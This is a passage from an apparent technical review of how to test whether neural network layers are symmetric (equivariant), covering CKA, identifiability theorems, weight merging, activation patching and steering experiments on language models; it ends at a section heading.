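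The test's main practical problem is that it loses power when nearly every input has a different output. With no filter, each of the 65,536 images is its own output, and normalized mutual information (NMI) is 1 even if the tester pairs the images at random, because a random pairing is still one-to-one. For the Laplacian, summing the pixels in each quarter reduced the number of distinct outputs from 45,707 to 486. A real network's layers produce continuous values, so practically every image has unique activations.

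### Comparing similarities

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues replace mutual information with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). This measure asks whether inputs that were similar to each other before the transformation are still similar after it. First, subtract the average activation over the sample. Then let K_ij be the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j, and K′_ij the same for the transformed inputs. CKA is

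CKA = Σ K_ij K′_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ K′_ij²),

where the sums run over all pairs. It is 1 if the two sets of similarities are equal up to a common factor.

If ρ(g) is an orthogonal matrix, meaning it preserves lengths and angles, then K′ = K and CKA is 1. A lower value therefore rules out equivariance under an orthogonal hidden action. Permutations and rotations are orthogonal, but other actions may not be. For the inputs (5, 2), (2, 5) and (4, 4), CKA under the swap is 1 for network A but about 0.95 for network B, although B is exactly equivariant. A change of coordinates would make B's action orthogonal, but CKA depends on the coordinates the network uses.

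CKA can miss equivariance altogether when the hidden action isn't linear. Schlesinger and colleagues replaced each output of the Laplacian with another, using a fixed one-to-one mapping. This loses no information, and NMI stayed at 1, but CKA dropped nearly to its level for randomly paired outputs.

In a milder case, they replaced the Laplacian's output v with a linear recoding of v together with the squares of some weighted sums of v's entries. This also loses no information, but the squares do not transform linearly, because (v₁ + v₂)² contains the product v₁v₂ as well as the squares of v₁ and v₂. NMI was again 1, and CKA was 0.738, far above the 0.007 for the Sobel filter. Fitted linear maps left an error of about 0.7, which someone could easily mistake for a lack of equivariance.

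CKA can also understate equivariance errors. In one test, the researchers rotated images by about 115 degrees and kept only some positions of a layer's channels, which causes aliasing. They knew the layer's hidden action from its design, so they could measure the true equivariance error, which rose from 13% to 22% while CKA stayed above 0.999. Small errors in every feature can leave the similarities between images almost intact.

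Bökman and colleagues prove that an orthogonal hidden action exists if a layer's outputs all have length 1 and the dot product of any two outputs stays the same whenever both inputs undergo the same transformation. Equal dot products mean that the outputs for transformed inputs form a rigid copy of the original outputs, so a rotation or reflection takes one set to the other. These maps compose in the same way as the input transformations because the condition also covers inputs that are already transformed. A CKA of 0.999 on a sample doesn't show that the condition holds, since the dot products must be exactly equal for all inputs.

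CKA ranked the four point-cloud networks in the expected order. The value of 1 − CKA was 0 for the exactly equivariant network, 0.009 for the one trained on rotated examples, 0.042 for the one trained without them, and 0.460 for the untrained one.

### Does training on rotated data make layers equivariant?

Schlesinger and colleagues then used CKA to test networks without built-in rotation symmetry, including convolutional networks, transformers and simpler designs. The networks recognised images, coloured greyscale ones, or predicted fluid flow and mechanical stress. The researchers trained each combination of network and data set ten times, with and without random rotations. The rotations raised CKA in the last layer on most tasks, but not on colouring, perhaps because it depends more on texture than on position.

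Comparing networks of the same architecture makes the result less dependent on CKA's assumptions, provided that training with rotations doesn't make the hidden action closer to orthogonal. But for the image recognition tasks, the result may add nothing to what we can learn from the outputs. An invariant layer also has a CKA of 1, and a classifier trained on rotated images should become more invariant near its output. CKA alone cannot distinguish this invariance from features that change in a regular way.

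In *SEIS*, Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) propose two scores meant to distinguish the two cases. They arrange a layer's activations in a matrix with one row for each grid position and one column for each combination of image and channel. For 100 images and 64 channels on a 4×4 grid, the matrix has 16 rows and 6,400 columns. They make a second matrix for the transformed images, then reduce each matrix to the main patterns of variation that together account for 99% of its variance.

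Canonical correlation analysis then looks for weighted sums of the patterns in each matrix that correlate as strongly as possible. If ρᵢ is the correlation of the i-th pair of sums, and wᵢ and vᵢ are the two lists of weights, the scores are

equivariance = average of ρᵢ,
invariance = average of ρᵢ·|cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|.

A high equivariance score means that a linear map can predict the new arrangement from the old one. A high invariance score requires the weights to match as well. To check the scores, Lin and colleagues transformed the activations of one layer directly. Both scores were close to 1 when they left the activations unchanged, and close to 0 for random activations. When they shifted, rotated or rescaled the activations, the equivariance score stayed above 0.85 while the invariance score dropped sharply.

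They then trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, to classify small photographs, and tested it with rotations of up to 15 degrees combined with slight shifts and rescaling. The equivariance score was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Training on transformed images raised the deepest layer's equivariance score from about 0.45 to 0.62 and its invariance score from about 0.28 to 0.41. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the equivariance score stayed between 0.44 and 0.59 and the invariance score never exceeded 0.06.

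The method from Lin and colleagues assumes that the hidden action rearranges positions in the same way in every channel, because it compares each channel with itself. They nevertheless present it as requiring no knowledge of the transformation. Schlesinger and colleagues tested the method on a steerable network, in which rotations also mix the channels. The equivariance score fell as if the layer had lost the information, although the network is equivariant by design.

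A low equivariance score therefore has two possible explanations. The layer may have lost information about position, or the transformation may exchange or mix its channels, as in the families of rotated features that Olah and colleagues found. Small rotations like those in the ResNet test probably exchange channels less than quarter turns would. Computing CKA for the same layer could help distinguish the two explanations, because permuting or rotating the channels among themselves doesn't lower CKA.

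## Must a network with symmetric outputs have symmetric layers?

If symmetric outputs guaranteed symmetric layers, nobody would need a separate test for the layers. The property to establish is *layerwise equivariance*, which means that for some choice of hidden actions ρ₁, ρ₂, …, every layer fᵢ satisfies

fᵢ(ρᵢ₋₁(g)x) = ρᵢ(g)fᵢ(x),

where ρ₀ is the action on the inputs and the last ρ is the action on the outputs. Stacking such layers always gives a symmetric network. The reverse does not hold for every network, but Shahverdi and colleagues prove it for a large class.

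### Symmetric networks with asymmetric layers

The simplest counterexample is Bökman and Kahl's network with a single idle neuron, ReLU(x1), whose output is invariant to the swap although its first layer is not equivariant. Setting the neuron's incoming weights to zero as well makes both layers equivariant without changing the function. Dead neurons, which output zero for every input, are a familiar problem in ReLU networks, and their arbitrary incoming weights can hide a symmetry in the same way.

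A network's outputs may also be symmetric only on the data. For example, if every image contains both a shape and its mirror image, a single filter for one orientation is enough. In a layerwise equivariant network with one filter, that filter would have to be its own mirror image, which would make it worse at telling the shapes apart. Bökman and Kahl suggest that textures can have this effect in real photographs. An elephant's skin shows the same texture in several orientations at once, so a small network may do better by recognising more textures than by recognising one texture in every orientation.

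They also give a one-dimensional example of how symmetric layers can reduce accuracy. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron must approximate |x|, which is invariant to changing the sign of x. A single neuron can't be exchanged with another, so an equivariant layer must give x and −x the same hidden value. This forces the incoming weight to be zero, and the network outputs 0 everywhere. The asymmetric network ReLU(x) equals |x| for positive x, so its average error is half as large if x and −x are equally common. With two neurons, a network with symmetric layers can represent |x| exactly, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

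### Which hidden actions ReLU allows

In a layerwise equivariant network, the activation function has to respect the symmetry too. Suppose a group element acts on a layer's values by an invertible matrix A before the ReLU and by an invertible matrix B after it. Then ReLU(Ax) = B·ReLU(x) for every x. Bökman and Kahl prove that A and B must be equal and can only reorder the values and rescale them by positive factors:

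1. Let x be −1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. The right side is 0, so column k of A has no negative entries. Since this holds for every k, A has none at all. Changing the −1 to 1 then shows that column k of A equals column k of B, so A = B.
2. Suppose a row of A has two positive entries, a in position j and b in position k. Let x be −b in position j, a in position k and 0 elsewhere. On the left, the row gives −ab + ab = 0. On the right, the ReLU first turns −b into 0, and the row gives ab, which is positive. So no row has two positive entries.
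3. Because A is invertible, every row and column has a nonzero entry. Each row therefore has exactly one, and A reorders the values and rescales them.

The hidden action of network B, (r, u) → (r−u, −u), is not of this kind, because u = x1−x2 bypasses the ReLU. But a plain ReLU network can produce the same effect, because

ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u.

Two neurons with opposite weights pass u through the ReLU, and the next weighted sum recovers it. The values r and u then appear between two ReLU steps, and the swap mixes them just as it does in B.

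This bypass also allows a symmetric network to have no hidden action, even though every neuron affects the output. Suppose a network adds three numbers using the hidden neurons ReLU(x1), ReLU(−x1), ReLU(x2+x3) and ReLU(−x2−x3), with output weights 1, −1, 1 and −1. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. The inputs (5, 2, 1) and (5, 1, 2) both give the hidden values (5, 0, 3, 0). If we exchange the first two numbers in each input, the hidden values become (2, 0, 6, 0) and (1, 0, 7, 0). A hidden action would have to map (5, 0, 3, 0) to both of these results, which no function can do.

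Again, another network computes the same function with symmetric layers, using only two neurons, ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s), where s = x1+x2+x3. So even when a symmetric network isn't layerwise equivariant, another network that computes the same function may be. Bökman and Kahl prove that every swap-invariant ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no constant terms computes the same function as some layerwise equivariant network of the same size.

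### From equal functions to hidden actions

Shahverdi and colleagues prove that a network with equivariant outputs is layerwise equivariant if its weights are *identifiable*. A function cannot fully determine the weights that produce it, because reordering the hidden neurons leaves the function unchanged. Weights are identifiable if any other weights with the same function differ from them only by a known kind of transformation of the hidden layers, which the following layer undoes. Exactly one such transformation must relate the two sets of weights.

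The proof is easiest to follow for an invariant network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is the activation function and reordering the neurons is the only allowed transformation.

1. Pick a group element g and replace the first weight matrix W₁ by W₁g. The new network computes W₂σ(W₁gx), which is f(gx).
2. Since f is invariant, f(gx) = f(x). The new network therefore computes the same function as the old one.
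3. By identifiability, exactly one reordering P_g of the neurons turns the old weights into the new ones, so W₁g = P_gW₁ and W₂ = W₂P_g⁻¹.
4. Therefore σ(W₁gx) = σ(P_gW₁x) = P_gσ(W₁x). In other words, transforming the input by g transforms the hidden values by P_g.

These reorderings also compose as the group elements do. For two group elements g and g′, W₁gg′ = P_gW₁g′ = P_gP_g′W₁. Only one reordering turns W₁ into W₁gg′ while matching the output weights, so P_gg′ = P_gP_g′. Linear maps fitted separately to a trained network's activations often don't compose this way.

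If the output is equivariant instead of invariant, step 1 also multiplies W₂ by the inverse of the output action. In a deeper network, only the first and last layers change in step 1, and identifiability then gives a transformation for every hidden layer.

In network A, the two neurons have incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Swapping the inputs turns these into (−1, 1) and (1, −1), the same two lists in reverse order, so P_g swaps the neurons. Step 3 fails in the network that adds three numbers, because swapping x1 and x2 changes the first neuron's incoming weights from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), which no neuron had before.

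The theorem also allows idle neurons if all their incoming and outgoing weights are zero and the rest of the network is identifiable. This is why Bökman and Kahl's counterexample satisfies the theorem only after the repair.

### Which networks are identifiable?

The answer depends on the activation function, which also determines the possible hidden actions. Shahverdi and colleagues collect the known results for plain layered networks:

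| Activation function | Allowed transformations of a hidden layer | Identifiability |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | reordering, sign changes | proved |
| a broad family of sigmoid-like functions | reordering | proved |
| powers tᵐ, with m large relative to the layer widths | reordering, rescaling by any nonzero factors | proved |
| none (linear layers, equal hidden widths) | any invertible matrix | proved |
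| ReLU, several hidden layers | at least reordering and positive rescaling | partial results |

The results in the first four rows cover every function such a network can compute, although the weights may first need the repair for idle neurons. The group must act linearly on the inputs and outputs, as permutations and rotations do. The proof also covers rotations of images in convolutional networks. It does not apply to some architectures with built-in permutation symmetry, such as DeepSets, because their layers cannot absorb an arbitrary linear transformation of the input.

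The bypass is one of the obstacles for ReLU networks. Still, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that are identifiable up to reordering and positive rescaling. "Open" means that weights in the set stay in it under sufficiently small changes. The theorem covers any symmetric network in this set, but symmetric networks are rare among all possible weights and might lie outside it.

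Grillo and Montúfar also construct an open set of ReLU networks whose functions no narrower network of the same depth can compute. The weights of these networks can still vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. Removing idle neurons is therefore not enough to make a ReLU network identifiable.

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, describe exactly when two ReLU networks compute the same function for inputs between 0 and 1, apart from some degenerate networks. They translate each network into a formula of a logic whose truth values lie between 0 and 1. Two networks agree if and only if the axioms of the logic turn one formula into the other. Some axioms correspond to reordering neurons, but others change several layers at once. One of these says that

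min(1, x + min(1, y+z)) = min(1, min(1, x+y) + z).

For inputs between 0 and 1, both sides equal min(1, x+y+z), which does not depend on the order of x, y and z. But a network that follows the left side adds y and z before adding x, so no action on its hidden units corresponds to exchanging x and y. The full list of ways in which different ReLU networks can compute the same function therefore explains how symmetric outputs can come from asymmetric layers.

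In attention networks, the heads, which compute separate weighted averages in parallel, correspond to neurons. The allowed transformations reorder the heads and multiply each head's output by an invertible matrix. Identifiability is an open problem for deep networks with ordinary softmax attention, but Shahverdi and colleagues cite a proof for single-head networks without the softmax.

For a single multi-head layer, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) proves identifiability up to reordering the heads if the heads use mutually perpendicular parts of the input space. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a single-layer result that instead merges heads with the same attention matrix. Neither result settles the case of many stacked layers.

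The theorem also does not cover networks with skip connections, which include most large networks in current use, such as standard transformers. A block with a skip connection and zero weights passes its input on unchanged, so networks of different effective depths can compute the same function. Even where the theorem applies, it does not predict which hidden actions training will produce.

### Tanh and GELU in trained networks

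Trained networks are only approximately symmetric, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. To test whether its predictions hold approximately, Shahverdi and colleagues trained small four-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Some classified the images, and others, called autoencoders, learned to reproduce them. During the second half of training, the researchers added a penalty for treating an image and its mirror image differently. The first activation function was either tanh or GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that allows the same bypass.

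The researchers then fitted a linear map on random noise images to predict the hidden values for a mirrored input from those for the original. The table gives the map's median relative error on new noise images.

| Position in the network | Autoencoder, tanh | Autoencoder, GELU | Classifier, tanh | Classifier, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after the first activation function | 0.029 | 0.40 | 0.077 | 0.19 |
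| after the next weighted sums | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.054 | 0.064 |

With tanh, many first-layer filters were symmetric or had a mirrored copy, sometimes with the opposite sign. Mirroring the image therefore reorders the hidden values and changes some of their signs, as the theorem predicts for tanh.

The GELU autoencoder instead had many pairs of filters that differed only in sign. Such pairs carry values through the nonlinearity, which helps the network copy its input. A linear action fits the first hidden layer poorly but fits better once the next weighted sums recombine the pairs, so a test of only that layer would miss the more regular behaviour.

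### Merging a network with its mirror image

Bökman and Kahl test a whole network at once by looking for a reordering of its channels. The idea comes from a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues (2022) that if two networks share an architecture and training data, the neurons of one can usually be reordered so that averaging the two sets of weights gives a network that works about as well.

Bökman and Kahl apply the conjecture to a network and its mirror image. Suppose a convolutional network trains on images that are as likely to appear mirrored as not. A second training run that starts from the flipped filters and sees the mirrored images is just as likely, and it produces the first network with every filter flipped. If the conjecture holds for this pair, some reordering of the channels nearly undoes the flips. If that reordering is also its own inverse, the filters nearly satisfy the constraint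 that defines a group convolution. Bökman and Kahl therefore conjecture that most convolutional networks trained in this way are close to group-convolutional ones.

Their test has five steps:

1. Flip every filter of the trained network to make its mirror image.
2. Reorder the channels of the mirror image so that their responses to the training images match those of the original as closely as possible.
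3. Average the two sets of weights.
4. Rescale the channels, because averaging imperfect copies reduces the variation in their responses.
5. Measure the accuracy of the merged network.

The result is the *barrier*, the share of accuracy that merging loses:

barrier = 1 − (accuracy of the merged network) / (average accuracy of the two networks).

If both networks are right on 90% of images and the merged one on 86.4%, the barrier is 0.04.

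Averaging is a good test because it removes the asymmetric part of the weights. For a given choice of hidden actions, averaging a network's weights over all their transformed versions gives the nearest weights with equivariant layers, a fact used in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026). Mirroring gives only two versions to average, so if the reordering is its own inverse, the merged network is exactly equivariant before the rescaling. The barrier then measures how much accuracy depends on the asymmetric part. In network A, the reordered mirror image is identical to the original, so merging changes nothing.

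Bökman and Kahl trained about 20 VGG11 networks of each type on CIFAR-10. For some, they added an invariance loss, which penalizes the difference between the outputs for an image and its mirrored copy. The invariance error in the table is the size of that difference relative to the size of the outputs. The last column gives the barrier for merging two separately trained networks of the same type.

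| Training | Invariance error | Barrier with own mirror image | Barrier with a separately trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| no mirrored images | 0.410 | 0.050 | not measured |
| mirrored images | 0.282 | 0.040 | 0.051 |
| mirrored images and invariance loss | 0.063 | 0.0019 | 0.037 |
| mirrored images, group convolutions | 0.000001 | 0.0009 | 0.066 |

The invariance loss constrains only the outputs, but it reduced the barrier almost to the level of the group-convolutional networks. The barrier between two separately trained networks with this loss was about twenty times as high, so the low barrier is not just due to these networks being easy to merge. This is strong evidence that the networks have an approximate hidden action that reorders their channels.

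The evidence is much weaker for networks trained in the ordinary way on mirrored images. The barrier between these networks and mirrored versions of themselves was 0.040, only about a fifth lower than with a separately trained network. Their outputs were also far from invariant, so the result is weak evidence on whether invariant outputs require equivariant layers.

The pattern is less clear for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Four of the networks in the next table learned from unlabeled images, using methods that reward similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, including mirrored copies.

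| Training | Image width in pixels | Invariance error | Barrier with own mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| labels, newer method | 224 | 0.284 | 0.055 |
| labels, older method | 224 | 0.228 | 0.038 |
| labels, older method | 225 | 0.162 | 0.056 |
| labels, older method, invariance loss | 224 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
| labels, older method, invariance loss | 225 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| no labels, MoCo v3 | 224 | 0.160 | 0.081 |
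| no labels, DINO | 224 | 0.169 | 0.166 |
| no labels, SimSiam | 224 | 0.174 | 0.121 |
| no labels, BYOL | 224 | 0.292 | 0.118 |

The width matters because ResNet-50 repeatedly halves the image's width, and these steps are not equivariant to mirroring when the width is even. At a width of 225 pixels, the network trained with the invariance loss was almost perfectly symmetric in both its outputs and its weights.

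But the invariance error does not predict the barrier across training methods. DINO and the older method at 225 pixels had similar errors, 0.169 and 0.162, yet DINO's barrier was three times as high. Merging lowered DINO's accuracy by about 12 percentage points, which is still less than the 20 points that Jordan and colleagues, who developed the rescaling step, lost when they merged two separately trained ResNet-50s.

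Bökman and Kahl do not explain the high barriers of the networks trained without labels. These networks may have layers that are less symmetric, or they may be harder to merge for other reasons. Merging two separately trained DINO networks would help distinguish these explanations, but they do not report this comparison. The matching step can also fail, as it sometimes did even on group-convolutional networks, where the correct pairs are known.

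The test can also miss a hidden action that doesn't simply reorder the channels. In network B, an extreme case, r and u both have incoming weights (1, −1), which become (−1, 1) in the mirror image. These weights average to zero, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input, even though B is exactly invariant and has an exact hidden action. A high barrier is therefore only weak evidence against symmetric layers, although a low one is good evidence for them.

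### Invariance without equivariant channels

Kvinge and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that ordinary networks become invariant mainly in their final layers. They trained ten ordinary convolutional networks on randomly rotated digits, along with ten networks with built-in equivariance to rotations by multiples of 45 degrees. All twenty were over 98% accurate. During training, the outputs and final features of the ordinary networks became more invariant, but the networks' channels did not become more equivariant, apart from a small jump at the start.

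Their measure assumes that each channel rotates with the image and keeps its place in the layer, so it counts an error when a rotation makes two channels swap places. They allowed for such swaps only in the networks with built-in equivariance, where the design specifies them.

Whether a layer counts as symmetric depends on the action assumed on its hidden values, as one of their small examples shows. It computes the average of two numbers in two steps, first h = (2x1, x2) and then (h1 + 2h2)/4. They assume that swapping the inputs should swap the hidden values, and under that assumption neither step is symmetric. But both steps are symmetric under another hidden action, (h1, h2) → (2h2, h1/2). For example, the inputs (5, 2) and (2, 5) give the hidden values (10, 2) and (4, 5), as this rule requires, and the output is 3.5 both times. The rule only reorders the hidden values and rescales them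 by positive factors, so it would still hold if a ReLU were applied to them.

Kvinge and colleagues also looked for rotated copies of filters, which would suggest that rotations exchange channels. They randomly chose filters from AlexNet networks trained on digits, rotated them by multiples of 90 degrees, and measured the distance to the nearest other filter in the same layer. The distance was zero in networks with built-in equivariance, but it did not shrink during training in ordinary networks. They describe this check as preliminary. It averages over all layers, so it could miss copies that appear in only some of them.

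The two sets of results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bökman and Kahl also found only limited layerwise equivariance in networks trained on transformed images without an invariance loss. Their strong results come from networks trained with that loss, which Kvinge and colleagues did not study. The transformations also differ. Mirroring moves each pixel exactly onto another, while a 45-degree rotation requires interpolation, which adds errors. Applying the merging test to the rotated-digit networks, with quarter turns to avoid interpolation, would show whether their channels swap places in a way the original measure could not detect.

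## How can interventions show that a network uses a symmetry?

A layer can have an exact hidden action that contributes nothing to the output, as with the idle copies of A's neurons that we added to network C. To find out what the symmetric behaviour depends on, one has to change the network's hidden values or weights and see what happens to the outputs. The causal criterion consists of two such tests:

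- *Sufficiency*: replace a layer's activations h(x) by ρ(g)h(x), run the rest of the network, and check that the output is the one for gx.
- *Necessity*: remove or disturb the proposed structure, and check that the invariance error rises.

Network A passes both tests. Its hidden values for (5, 2) are (3, 0). Exchanging them gives (0, 3), and the last step outputs 3, as it does for (2, 5). If we delete the second neuron, the output is still 3 for (5, 2) but drops to 0 for (2, 5). The invariance error rises from 0 to 3, so the network's invariance depends on both neurons.

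A necessity test should disturb the relation between the neurons and measure the invariance error, divided by how much the output normally varies. A fall in accuracy is not enough. If we halve both of A's output weights, it outputs 1.5 for either order, which is wrong but invariant. Deleting both neurons removes the whole structure, but the output is then 0 for every input, which is also invariant. Because heavy damage anywhere in a network may raise the invariance error, the test also needs a control, such as disturbing an unrelated part of the same size and comparing the results.

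### Testing sufficiency when the output is invariant

If the output is invariant, then f(gx) = f(x), so the sufficiency test requires only that the output stay the same. Any change that the later layers discard will pass. In network A, the output would still be 3 if we replaced (3, 0) with (1, 2) or left it unchanged.

The remedy is to measure the result at a layer that is not yet invariant. For the input (5, 2), network A's weighted sums before the ReLU are (3, −3). Swapping them gives (−3, 3), which the ReLU turns into (0, 3), the same hidden values that (2, 5) produces. Leaving the sums unchanged now fails the test because it gives (3, 0) instead.

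Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps for vertical and horizontal flips in AlexNet. For vertical flips, the map after the first layer removed nearly all the extra classification errors caused by flipping, so it clearly had an effect. For horizontal flips, AlexNet made hardly any extra errors even without a map, so a low error rate with the map is little evidence that the map had an effect.

The problem also disappears when the output should transform. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game on an 8×8 grid. Half the training games used the ordinary names of the squares, and half used the same names scrambled. Renaming the squares in the input should rename the predicted moves.

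The researchers estimated one orthogonal matrix that turns activations for ordinary games into activations for the same games with scrambled names. They then gave the network an ordinary game, applied the matrix at a single layer, and scored the predictions against the scrambled game. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing. The score was −2.9 without the matrix and close to 1 when they applied it at any layer except the eighth, which is the last.

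This is strong evidence of sufficiency for one transformation. A group action on the hidden states would also require the matrix's powers to match repeated renamings, which the network never saw in training.

### Interchange interventions

The sufficiency test needs a proposed rule ρ(g). An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, takes the new hidden values from a second input instead:

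1. Run the network on a source input and record some of its hidden values.
2. Run it on a base input, but replace the same hidden values by the recorded ones.
3. Finish the run and compare the output with a prediction.

Let the base be (5, 2) and the source (1, 8). Patching both of A's neurons changes the hidden values from (3, 0) to (0, 7) and the output from 3 to 7.

In network B, patching single neurons is less informative. The hidden values (r, u) are (3, 3) for the base and (0, −7) for the source, and patching r alone gives an output of −3. Patching the invariant part, 2r−u, and the part that changes sign, u, separately tells us more. Patching 2r−u while holding u fixed changes the output from 3 to 7, and patching u while holding 2r−u fixed leaves it at 3. So only the invariant part affects the output, even though no single neuron carries it.

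*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) calls a patch in new coordinates a *distributed* interchange intervention. For large networks, distributed alignment search finds the coordinates by training a rotation of the activations until the patches produce the outputs that a hypothesis predicts.

### Causal abstraction

The predictions come from an algorithm that the network is supposed to implement. The algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and one can intervene on these variables too. An *alignment* assigns each variable its own group of hidden values, along with a function that translates those values into a value of the variable. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if

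τ(run of the network under i) = run of the algorithm under ω(i)

for every intervention i that the alignment covers. Here τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates the interventions. In words, it makes no difference whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate and then intervene on the algorithm. In practice, researchers report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patches for which the two outputs agree.

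Network A might implement either of two algorithms. Both record the order of the inputs, as an algorithm for images might record an orientation, and discard that order before the output.

- *Choosing*: set O = 1 if x1 ≥ x2 and O = 0 otherwise. Output x1−x2 if O = 1 and x2−x1 if O = 0.
- *Signed difference*: compute U = x1−x2, whose sign records the order. Output |U|.

Both always give the right distance, and O can be read from A's neurons because O is 0 exactly when the second neuron is above zero. To test the choosing algorithm, take the base (5, 2) and the source (1, 4). The source has O = 0, so patching this value into the base run makes the algorithm output 2−5 = −3. Patching the source values of A's two neurons into the base run sets them to (0, 3), and the network outputs 3. The outputs differ, so network A does not implement this algorithm. If we align U with h1−h2 instead, the network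 and the signed-difference algorithm agree for every base and source.

One of Geiger and colleagues' own illustrations also fails this test. Their network computes the larger of two positive numbers as half the sum of ReLU(x1−x2), ReLU(x2−x1) and ReLU(x1+x2). They summarise the first two neurons as a variable that selects x1 or x2. This summary is right for every ordinary run, but when those two neurons are patched using the same base and source as before, the algorithm selects 2 and the network outputs (0+3+7)/2 = 5.

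Even the successful alignment doesn't prove that A represents the order of its inputs, because a third algorithm that computes the distance directly, aligned with h1+h2, passes the same tests. Showing that a network computes an orientation and then discards it requires reading a value that still depends on the orientation, as in the test on A's weighted sums.

### Groups inside language models

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to multiply a sequence of group elements and write down each running product. They used two eight-element groups in which order matters: D8 (the rotations and reflections of a square) and Q8 (the quaternion group). Each product consists of a part that doesn't depend on the order of the factors and one bit that does.

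The researchers reversed this bit in the activations at the written product, without changing the text, and checked the bit in the model's next product. In both groups, reversing the bit multiplies the product s by an element z that commutes with all the others. For the next factor m,

m(sz) = (ms)z,

so the next product should also be multiplied by z. This makes the experiment a sufficiency test with an output that transforms.

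The next bit matched the edited product in 80% of cases for Q8 and 91% for D8, compared with about 2% after edits in random directions. Changing the next factor while keeping the edit changed the answer accordingly, so the edit didn't just force a fixed answer. Mistral-7B gave similar results. However, the correct bit after an edit is always the opposite of the original one, so we can't tell from these scores whether the model multiplied the edited product by the next factor or the edit reversed the result afterwards.

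*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied a symmetry that Llama-3.1-8B learned without special training. The answer to "what month is six months after August?" stays the same if we add 12 to the number of months. The model's activations for the months lie on a circle, so it might find the answer by moving around that circle.

Interchange interventions showed that the model computes 6+8 = 14 around layer 18, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers patched the result from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered with the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. It never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers. So the activations at layer 18 are not yet invariant to adding 12, and the later layers have to make the answer invariant.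 That step often fails, since 63% of patches from questions about months that the model answered incorrectly still revealed the right sum.

The patches between tasks are convincing because the researchers fitted the coordinates for each task separately and did not train the patches to turn a month into a number. The network does have a circular representation, but it does the addition elsewhere.

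### Backup components

A network may have more than one way to produce the same symmetric output. Suppose a network outputs the larger of A's answer and C's answer. If we delete A's second neuron, A gives 0 for (2, 5), but C still gives 3. If we instead remove C's sorting step, C gives −3, but A still gives 3. Either change alone preserves the invariance, but making both breaks it, because the network then outputs 3 for (5, 2) and 0 for (2, 5). A tester who removed only one part at a time would wrongly conclude that the invariance depends on neither.

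Shih and colleagues found signs of such a difference between their two groups. For Q8, disabling one attention connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. For D8, disabling any single component removed at most 24%, but disabling four connections together removed 68.7%.

Patching and removal can also disagree without any backup mechanism. Suppose two components each add 1 to a score on the base input and −3 on the source input, and the model's decision depends on the sign of the total. Removing one component lowers the base total from 2 to 1, which leaves the decision unchanged. Patching in one component's source value lowers the total to −2, which reverses the decision. The general reason is that patching changes the total by the difference between a component's contributions on the two inputs, while removal changes it only by the contribution on the base input (*A Theory of Conditional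 Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, 2026).

Testers can look for backup components by changing several components at once. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports 185 experiments on GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models. In 171 of them, patching two places together made the interaction predicted by their connection over ten times as visible, in mean square. But the number of combinations grows quickly, so a negative result from a few of them doesn't rule out a backup.

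### Activations outside the normal range

If we patch only A's second neuron from (2, 5) into (5, 2), the hidden values become (3, 3) and the output 6. No input makes both neurons positive, so the network never enters this state on its own. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that interchange interventions use only values the network reaches on actual inputs. That is true of the patched values, but it may be impossible for them to occur together with the unpatched ones. Changing coordinates doesn't prevent this. When we patched u alone in network B, keeping 2r−u at 3 required r = −2, which a ReLU cannot produce.

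Moving activations in a straight line causes a similar problem when they lie on a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved Llama's activations from one weekday to another. When they followed a curve fitted through the normal activations, the most probable answer changed from day to day in order. When they followed a straight line, which cuts across the circle formed by the days, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some tasks unrelated words became more probable than any expected answer.

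These experiments used layer 28, so they do not contradict the finding that Llama adds months as ordinary numbers. Feucht and colleagues found that the circle for the answer appears only around layers 22 to 25, after the addition. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that changing the angle that encodes the answer works consistently in later layers, while changing the input's angle has little effect. The circle seems to matter for producing the answer but not for calculating it.

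The size of a change matters as well as its direction, because an oversized change may make later layers produce an answer even if they would normally respond to something else. Shih and colleagues examined steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to make it perform a task, in this case translating into Spanish or putting verbs into the past tense. The vectors that worked were 26 times as long as the natural difference between the relevant activations in Llama and 77 times as long in Qwen. At the natural size, they had almost no effect. When Feucht and colleagues steered the sums, they had to enlarge the change tenfold, so their patches are better evidence than their steering.

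### Parasite features

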